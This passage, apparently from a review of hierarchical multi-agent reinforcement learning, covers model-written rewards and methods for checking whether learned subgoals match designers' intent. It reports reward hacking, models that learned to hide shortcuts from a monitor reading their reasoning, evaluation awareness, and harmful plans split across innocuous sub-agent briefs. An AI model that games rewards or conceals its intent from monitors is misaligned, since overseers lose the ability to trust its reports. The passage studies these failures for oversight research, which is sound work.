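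In two unseen kitchens, the program raised the task reward by 58.2% and 52.5% over the built-in rewards. Urgun also ran simulated battles with ten allied units, comparing GARDEN with two simpler searches that had the same number of candidates. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over ten training runs.

| Source of the extra reward | 10 units against 11 | 10 against 10, random types |
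|---|---|---|
| Built into the benchmark | 27.3 | 74.6 |
| Search in the style of Eureka | 87.6 | 70.8 |
| Search with a fixed report on training | 91.2 | 77.1 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 |

GARDEN's language model can inspect anything from the training runs and write its own analyses. In one kitchen, it found that the cooks had left the second pot empty through eight recorded episodes. It revised the reward to account for unused pots, among other changes, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a five-against-six battle, units trained with its first reward won 22 of 256 episodes. The model then removed each unit's penalty for dying, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and changed several other terms. Units trained with the new reward won 238. The penalty may have taught units to avoid fighting, but the other changes make it impossible to be sure.

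These results are good evidence for part of what Su and colleagues predicted, since one program worked across different layouts and team sizes. But the built-in rewards may be a weak baseline, because the usual Overcooked setup phases out its extra rewards during training, while Urgun kept them constant to match the new program. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each simpler search, and Urgun ran each search only once.

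The benefit of a better search depends on the task. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a similar system, in which a language-model agent reads the full history of earlier attempts before writing new rewards. It clearly beat five other searches at controlling a power grid, where most of the other searches never completed a test scenario. At controlling traffic lights, with a separate learner at each junction, all the methods performed about equally well. Drivers' delays give the learners feedback at every step, so a well-designed reward had less to add.

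### Subtasks as well as rewards

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) first uses language models to split the task into subtasks, unlike the searches in Overcooked, which leave it whole. For two robot arms that must lift a pot together, one model proposes three lists of subtasks and then merges them into a single list. That list can include approaching the handles, gripping them, lifting the pot slightly and lifting it all the way.

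For each subtask, a model writes a reward for the whole team, and the robots train on it with MAPPO. A second model that can interpret images then judges whether they have succeeded, using snapshots of an attempt and a table of positions. If they have failed, it uses graphs of the reward's parts to suggest changes. The reward can be revised up to three times. In one case, the robots never lifted a pot by 5 centimetres because the reward for lifting was too weak compared with the reward for keeping the pot level. The revised code raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200 and halved the weight on keeping the pot level. Training on the next subtask starts from the policy learned so far.

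These subtasks are stages of training, not subgoals that a manager assigns. After training, there is no manager, and each robot acts on its own observations.

Choi and colleagues tested three tasks. In Gate, two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gap without colliding. In Seesaw, one robot steadies a seesaw while the other climbs it to a platform. Lift is the pot task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the best three of five complete runs of each method.

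| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward supplied with the simulator | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| CRAFT's final rewards, without the stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Stages, without revising the rewards | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Eureka | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

Both the stages and the revisions seem to matter, except in Gate, where Eureka did slightly better without stages. Eureka had nine training runs instead of its usual 80. Leaving out the two worst runs also raises the averages. In Seesaw, two of CRAFT's five runs never succeeded, so its average over all five is about 36%. A policy trained for Gate succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on two physical robots without further training.

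The judge's verdict matched the true outcome in 30 of 35 attempts at the final tasks (86%). A judge that rejected every attempt would have been right 66% of the time, because 23 of the attempts were failures. The judge rejected all 23 failures but accepted only 7 of the 12 successes. Rejecting a good policy is the safer error in CRAFT, because it only leads to more training. The judge also relied more on the table of positions than on the images, so, like the judge of sub-agent reports in LEAD-RL, it could miss faults that don't appear in the evidence it uses.

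### What selection by task reward secures

Model-written rewards often fail, but testing them on the task catches many of the failures. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model's code gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. In a simpler task, avoiding lava, agents succeeded 38.2% of the time with rewards the model wrote in a single attempt and 64.4% with no extra reward. A search that selects rewards by success rate would drop ones like these.

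This protection differs from that of potential-based shaping, which guarantees before any training that the best policy won't change. Selection can protect against a bad reward only after agents have trained on it, and only under the conditions tested. The Eureka-style search in Urgun's experiment chose the best of its six candidates on the development battles, but that reward did worse than the built-in one in unseen battles with random units. Neither of Urgun's searches includes the original reward among the candidates, so the chosen reward could be worse than the original. Including the original would be an easy precaution.

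Selection also can't correct the task reward. Suppose a warehouse operator wants packages delivered without accidents, but the task reward counts only deliveries. A model writes three candidates, which produce these hypothetical results.

| What the candidate pays for | Deliveries per shift | Near-collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Getting closer to the assigned shelf | 50 | 6 |
| The same, minus a penalty for passing too close | 48 | 0 |
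| Every pickup | 0 | 0 |

The search rightly rejects the third candidate, whose robots pick up and drop the same package all day. It also rejects the second, which accounts for safety and which the operator would have preferred, because it results in two fewer deliveries. This weakens the argument that language models will fill in what people forget to specify, since the model included safety and the search discarded it.

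Eureka's own tests had a similar result. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid learning to run and describe what to improve after each round. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one from the automatic search, so a search that scored only speed would have rejected it. But its gait was steadier, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

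The pot-lifting test shows the same weakness in a team. Choi and colleagues had Eureka select rewards by success rate, counting an attempt as successful if the pot rose more than 10 centimetres and stayed roughly level. The success rate didn't depend on how the arms held the pot, and they learned to twist around it, sometimes lifting it through accidental contact, in ways that would be hard to reproduce on real robots. CRAFT's arms usually gripped the handles first, because gripping them was a subtask with its own reward and check. A fault that none of the subtasks covers could still go undetected.

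Selecting model-written rewards by task reward prevents agents from being selected for collecting the language model's bonuses, but it can make them better at exploiting the task reward. Urgun and Gungor's claim that it prevents reward hacking therefore holds only for the bonuses. For example, if a search used the proxy from Osei's cleaning experiment to choose among model-written rewards, it could easily select one with a bonus for hiding dirt under rugs.

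## Checking that learned subgoals match the intended aim

If a search selects rewards by task score, the same score can't show whether the agents do what their designers wanted. That requires a separate check, which in a hierarchy includes the subgoals.

### Three claims about a subgoal

An engineer who reports that a subgoal "matches the aim" could be making any of three claims:

- *Obedience*: the worker does what the subgoal says.
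- *Usefulness*: reaching the subgoal advances the task, as measured by the task reward.
- *Approval*: the designers would accept the subgoal, and the way the worker pursues it, if they knew all the consequences.

In each of these warehouse cases, only one of the claims is true.

| Order to robot 4 | What happens | Obedience | Usefulness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to shelf 12" | The robot gets there by crossing a walkway reserved for staff, and the shelf is empty | Yes | No | No |
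| "Cut through the staff break room" | The robot stops at the door, though the route would have saved 20 seconds | No | Yes | No |
| "Check that the fire exit is clear" | The robot drives past the exit, and the task reward counts only deliveries | No | No | Yes |

A subgoal's usefulness depends on what would happen if the worker reached it, so the break-room order is useful even though the robot never gets through the door.

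### Swapping and removing subgoals

An engineer can test whether a worker follows its subgoals by restarting the simulator from a saved moment, giving the same worker a different subgoal and comparing what it does. If robot 4 drives to the same place whether its subgoal is shelf 12 or shelf 7, it is not following the subgoal.

Research on agents that learn to communicate has a measure for this. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) calls it the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter changes one agent's message and records how the other agent's action probabilities change. For a single step, the measure is the mutual information between message m and action a:

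$$I = \sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a \mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

If the two orders are equally common, and robot 4 goes to the shelf it was sent to 90% of the time and to the other shelf otherwise, the influence is 0.53 bits, compared with 0 for a robot that ignores its orders. But a robot that goes to the wrong shelf 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits. Because the measure doesn't distinguish between these two robots, the engineer still has to compare each destination with the order.

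Whether subgoals are useful has to be tested separately, by comparing the task reward with and without them. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) made this comparison for messages between agents that had no manager. For agents that learned to communicate from reward alone, adding a working message channel changed the average reward by 0.017 in one game and −0.030 in another, both well within the margin of error. Agents that also learned to send compressed descriptions of what they observed gained 0.266 and 0.807.

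Removing subgoals from a trained worker can instead overstate their importance. A worker that never received an empty subgoal during training may freeze when it gets one, even if its usual subgoals were worthless. Replacing the subgoal with a random one of the usual form is safer. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) applies this idea during training, using a single puzzle-solving model that contains a manager and a worker. One version trains with the manager's learned directions, another with random directions of the same length, and a third with no subgoals. The random version keeps the extra connections and the extra training signal, so if it performs as well as the learned version, the content of the subgoals isn't helping.

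None of these tests covers approval. A robot that obediently takes a useful shortcut through the break room passes them all.

### Changing the environment to separate two goals

A worker can pass a swap test and still have learned the wrong meaning for an order. Suppose shelf 12 stood at the end of an aisle and held red crates throughout training. The worker could have learned that "go to shelf 12" means "find the label 12", "drive to the end of that aisle" or "find the red crates", since all three fit the training data. To find out which it learned, the engineer moves the label to a shelf in the middle of the aisle and the red crates to a different aisle, then gives the same order.

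The engineer should record where the robot goes as well as whether it succeeds, because it can succeed by luck, as some CoinRun agents did when they hit the moved coin by accident. If the warehouse robot reaches the label in 10 of 30 trials, it could be picking among the three places at random. But if it goes to the end of the aisle in all the other 20, it is mostly following position.

An agent can also go to the wrong place because its internal picture of the environment is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reconstructed a language-model agent's picture of a grid from its activations, the numbers inside the network, and compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the reconstructed one. The moves were broadly consistent with the reconstructed grid, so a move that looks like a mistake may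 be sensible given what the agent believes. Like the CoinRun experiments, this work involved only one agent.

Changing the environment tests whether the worker follows an order as intended, because it shows which goal the worker has learned to pursue when given that order. But these tests can only distinguish between goals that someone suspects coincided during training. If shelf 12 was also the only shelf under a bright lamp, and nobody noticed, the test above would not rule out that the worker had learned to go to the brightly lit shelf.

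### Decoding subgoals that nobody wrote

To run a swap test, the engineer has to know what the subgoal means. When a manager's subgoal is a list of numbers, as in the feudal network that played video games, the engineer first has to work out what the numbers represent. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict something a person can interpret from those numbers, such as which aisle the worker will be in ten steps later. The engineer then tests the probe on examples it was not trained on.

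High accuracy alone is weak evidence, because if 80% of orders send the robot to shelf 12, a probe that always answers "shelf 12" is right 80% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026) lists controls for problems like this in probes of language models. One trains the same probe on shuffled labels, and another predicts from the input text without using the model's activations. The input text alone explained much of what had looked like an early decision inside the model. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes did about as well as they did with shuffled labels. Afterwards, accuracy rose, levelling off at about layers 16 to 20.

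Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from evidence that behaviour depends on the information, which researchers get by changing the activations and observing the result. The two kinds of evidence disagreed in the grid study, where researchers could decode the agent's map but changing one layer at a time was ineffective.

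For teams, *Escaping Local Views* (2026) combines decoding with intervention. Its agents learn "concepts" without labels while they train on StarCraft battles, and the method matches each concept to the part of the observation that it helps to reconstruct. In one trained team, one concept tracked a particular enemy unit and another tracked the direction of movement. The experimenters then forced single concepts on or off during play. For two of the concepts, the win rate stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 whether the concept was on or off, while others affected it more. These concepts describe the situation rather than carry a manager's orders, but the same procedure would work on a manager's subgoal vector.

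*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for a car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. In a warehouse, the same probing could show whether robot 4 misread its order or wrongly predicted where robot 5 was going.

A probe detects only what an engineer trained it to detect. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more open-ended search, extracting many features from the text of language-model agents during training and rating how useful each is for understanding their behaviour. Features that reveal failures or bugs in the environment receive the top rating. One highly rated feature was the use of "our", "my" and "your" when agents proposed alliances.

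Decoding makes it possible to test obedience, but not the other two claims. It can also be too coarse. For example, a probe output of "near shelf 12" could mean either the front of the shelf or the aisle behind it.

### Comparing reward functions

When the subgoal reward is readable code, an engineer can check it before any agent trains by comparing it with a second reward that expresses what the subgoal is supposed to mean. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because two rewards can give different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

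EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes both differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, each drawn at random from distributions that the engineer chooses. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel it exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences of scale:

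$$D(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues tested it on rewards learned in a maze. Some of these rewards produced good policies in that maze but had a large EPIC distance from the true reward, and the policies trained on them did badly after a wall moved.

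The distance depends on which transitions the engineer includes in the sample. Suppose the intended and written rewards both give 1 when the robot arrives at its shelf, which happens in a tenth of the transitions. The written reward also gives 1 when the robot stops in the aisle behind the shelf. If that happens in 1 of every 100 transitions, the distance is 0.16, leaving out the shaping correction. If it happens in 1 of every 10,000, the distance falls to 0.017, which looks like near-perfect agreement even though a trained robot could stop behind the shelf every time.

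EPIC also assumes that both rewards give sensible values for any transition. It samples states independently, so some of the transitions it tests are impossible, such as a robot crossing a building in one step, and a learned reward may give meaningless values for them. A later method, DARD, uses a model of how the environment changes to stay closer to possible transitions. STARC, another family of distances, comes with proofs that the distance bounds how much true reward an agent could lose, in the worst case, by optimising the wrong function.

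All three compare rewards for a single decision-maker, so they could show that each of two robots has the right reward for its own deliveries without showing that the robots will compete for the same aisle. They also need a correct reward to compare with, and if the designers could write one in full, they could train on it. The comparison is therefore most practical for small pieces of the system, such as the definition of "at shelf 12".

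A close match doesn't guarantee good training either. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) tried four subgoal rewards for the worker in Director, a single agent that learns from images. For a goal at (3, 4), the rewards are as follows.

| Subgoal reward | At the goal, (3, 4) | Twice as far out, (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product of state and goal | 25 | 50 |
| The same, scaled by the goal's length | 1 | 2 |
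| Cosine-max, Director's own choice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minus the distance to the goal | 0 | −5 |

The first two reward the worker for overshooting. Even so, all three rewards based on inner products worked well across tasks, while the distance-based reward, the most literal way of writing "be at the goal", did substantially worse. Researchers can work out what a reward favours from its formula, but they have to train an agent to find out what it learns from that reward.

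### Verifying against a specification

Some requirements are easier to state as rules than as rewards. In linear temporal logic, the rule that a crate must cross the weighing scale before it enters the dispatch bay is

$$\neg\,\text{bay}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{scale}$$

which reads "not in the bay until it has been on the scale". An engineer can test the rule in two ways. A *model checker* examines every state that a mathematical model of the warehouse can reach, and either proves the rule or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. A *monitor* watches actual runs and reports violations.

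Model checking quickly becomes impractical as a team grows. In the large Dematic layout, the workers' locations allow more than 10⁷⁴ combinations, before counting what they carry. Monitoring still works for large teams, but it proves less. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Another approach is to simplify the policy before checking it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses logical rules extracted from trained policies and introduces measures of how those rules change during training, for both single agents and teams. An engineer could compare a rule such as "if carrying an unweighed crate, go to the scale" directly with the specification. But the rules are an abstraction of the policy, so a proof about them doesn't automatically apply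 to the network that controls the robot.

When a subgoal is a logical rule, verification tests whether the agents obey it. Verification tests approval only against the requirements that the designers managed to write down. Agents can pass verification and still fail the task. Without learned waypoints, the safety controller that Guo and colleagues built kept nearly all agents safe, but many did not reach their goals. The wording of the rule also matters. The formula above requires the crate to reach the scale eventually. A common weaker version requires only that the crate not enter the bay before reaching the scale, so a robot that never moves satisfies it.

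The events need checking as well as the rule. A person supplies the labelling function that Zheng and Yu use to recognise events. If that function registered "on the scale" whenever a robot drove within a metre of the scale, an unweighed crate could pass verification.

### Reviewing written briefs

An orchestrator's subgoals are already in words, so a person or another model can read them before any sub-agent starts. Reading them is the most direct test of approval, and it can also catch some useless subgoals. It would probably have caught most of the hacking plans that one source wrote in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because nearly all of them explicitly described bypassing the tests.

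A person reviewing subgoals assumes that the worker interprets the words in the same way. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) protects this assumption by freezing the low-level agent after training it on instructions from people. The high-level agent can then use only commands that the low-level agent can already follow, and in the paper these commands stayed meaningful. If both levels kept learning together, "fetch the blue crate" could come to mean something different to them than it does to a person. Klissarov and colleagues point out that not every method produces behaviour that people can interpret, even in hierarchies with one physical agent.

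Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter more when bad briefs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 briefs are bad, and the reviewer flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags 9 bad briefs and 99 good ones, so a person who follows up must check an average of 12 flagged briefs to find each bad one.

A bad plan can also consist of briefs that each look harmless. One sub-agent might list customers' delivery addresses while another lists the dates when each customer will be away. A reviewer who reads one brief at a time would approve both, since either could be part of ordinary scheduling, but together they show which houses will be empty and when.

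### Scoring on an objective kept out of training

The designers can also measure things they care about but never reward. Before training, the warehouse operator could decide to track the number of near-collisions, the age of the oldest waiting order and the distance each picker walks, and leave all three out of the reward. After training, the operator compares these figures with those of the old system. This tests whether the designers would approve of the result, as far as the measures capture what they care about, and it evaluates the whole system rather than one subgoal.

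The check works best when the held-out measure is close to the intended aim. For Osei's cleaning robot, counting the dirt in the bin revealed the failure at once. If a proxy is only slightly wrong, the difference can be too small to notice.

An objective is no longer held out once the operator uses it to choose between policies. Suppose eight policies are equally safe, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measured safety score. The policy with the highest score will, on average, look about 2.8 points (1.42 standard deviations) safer than it is. The operator therefore needs fresh measurements of the chosen policy, ideally on a measure not used to choose it.

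Language models may also recognise when they are being tested. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's newest model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, and the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. A held-out score from an obvious test may therefore not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. A bad score also doesn't show which level of the hierarchy is at fault.

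### Why teams are harder to check

In a team, the effect of one robot's subgoal depends on the other robots' subgoals. Suppose a manager can send each of two robots either to small crates or to a heavy crate that takes both robots to move.

| Robot A's subgoal | Robot B's subgoal | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small crates | Small crates | 4 |
| Heavy crate | Small crates | 2 |
| Small crates | Heavy crate | 2 |
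| Heavy crate | Heavy crate | 10 |

The manager has learned to send both robots to small crates. An engineer replaces A's subgoal and the reward drops from 4 to 2, then restores it and replaces B's, with the same result. Both subgoals appear useful, and the test has missed that the team is earning less than half of what it could. Adding up the two single changes predicts a loss of 4 from changing both, when in fact the team gains 6. The difference of 10 is the *interaction* between the subgoals:

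$$10 - 2 - 2 + 4 = 10$$

Testing robots one at a time can also miss dangers that arise only when they operate together. Suppose robot A is allowed to wait at the north end of a corridor and robot B at the south end. If each is tested while the other stays at its charging station, staff can always leave by the free end. On a real shift, both robots wait in the corridor at once and block both exits, so staff can't get out.

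Khorasani and colleagues give a formula for one agent's subgoals that could help. It measures the effect of achieving a whole set of subgoals 𝒜 on the final goal X_n while preventing another set ℬ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X_n \mid do(X_{\mathcal{A}}=1),\, do(X_{\mathcal{B}}=0)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[X_n \mid do(X_{\mathcal{A}}=0),\, do(X_{\mathcal{B}}=0)\right]$$

"Do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. Measuring subgoals as a set matters in the pickaxe example because wood and stone have an effect only together. For a team, 𝒜 could contain subgoals from several robots, though nobody has yet tested the formula that way.

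There are too many possible changes to test them all. With 24 workers and 22 zones, an engineer can change one worker's zone at a given moment in 504 ways, two workers' zones in 121,716 ways, and three workers' zones in more than 18 million ways. It therefore makes sense to start with workers that share an aisle, a door or a crate. Random sampling is likely to find only common failures. If 1% of two-worker changes fail, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

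The engineer must also decide what the rest of the team does after a replacement. If the manager may reassign the other robots, they can cover for the one with the bad subgoal, which makes that subgoal look less important than it is. If the others must keep their orders, the test measures a situation that the manager would have changed. Comparing both versions shows how much the team depends on the manager's corrections.

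### When a check becomes a reward

Designers may want to use a good check as a training reward. For example, if swap tests show that workers ignore their orders, designers could reward the workers for being influenced by them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did almost exactly this by adding the influence of a message on the listener's actions to the listener's training objective, which gives the speaker a reason to learn to communicate. This can be a good way to train, but the influence score then loses most of its value as evidence, because a listener could raise it by moving left or right according to the message, whether or not the message helped.

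The problem is worse when the check relies on an agent's written reasoning. Suppose an honest solution earns an average reward of 0.6 and a shortcut earns 1, and the designers subtract 0.5 whenever the agent's reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. A shortcut the agent mentions now earns 0.5, less than an honest solution, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and the monitor that reads the reasoning then finds fewer problems.

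Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% drop was in how often words related to hacking appeared, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If that rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, far less than the drop in wording suggests.

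The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same pattern a year and a half earlier. Penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent.

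Hierarchies of language models have more text of this kind, since managers write briefs and sub-agents write reports. Rewarding managers for briefs that a reviewer approves would teach them to write briefs that win approval, which would make the reviewer a weaker check on what sub-agents are actually asked to do. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but uses what they find to repair its training environments. These repairs remove the opportunity for a shortcut, which would remain if training penalised the reasoning and so removed only the evidence.

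### A workable order

The checks are easiest to interpret if the first one tests whether workers follow their subgoals. If workers ignore their subgoals, replacing a subgoal is no test of whether it was a good one.

1. Test the definition of each subgoal on a few hand-made cases, such as a robot just behind the shelf, and compare reward functions where a trusted version exists.
2. Decode the subgoals if they are vectors, then swap them for one worker at a time.
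3. Separate the goals that coincided in training by changing the environment.
4. Replace subgoals for single workers, then for pairs and small groups that share something, and record the task reward.
5. Monitor full-team runs against rules for what must never happen, and prove the rules where the system is small enough.
6. Have people read a sample of subgoals or briefs, with each team's set kept together.
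7. Score the finished system on the held-out objectives.

The held-out score comes last because it becomes less useful as a test each time someone repairs the system in response to it. If the score is bad, the engineer should repair the system and then test it on a measure that nobody has used yet.

Nobody has published a run of all seven steps on one team, and a system that passed them could still fail in ways they don't cover. The workers may meet a layout, a teammate or a combination of orders that no test included. Two goals that the tests didn't distinguish may call for different behavior in use, and a language model may behave differently once it no longer appears to be in a test. Rare violations can also become frequent at scale. A company with 100 warehouses and three shifts a day runs 300 shifts daily, so a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 shifts, which 3,000 clean test shifts can barely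 rule out, would mean an incident about every three days. The seven steps also wouldn't reveal a requirement that the designers never thought to mention, such as that the robots shouldn't wake the people who live next door.
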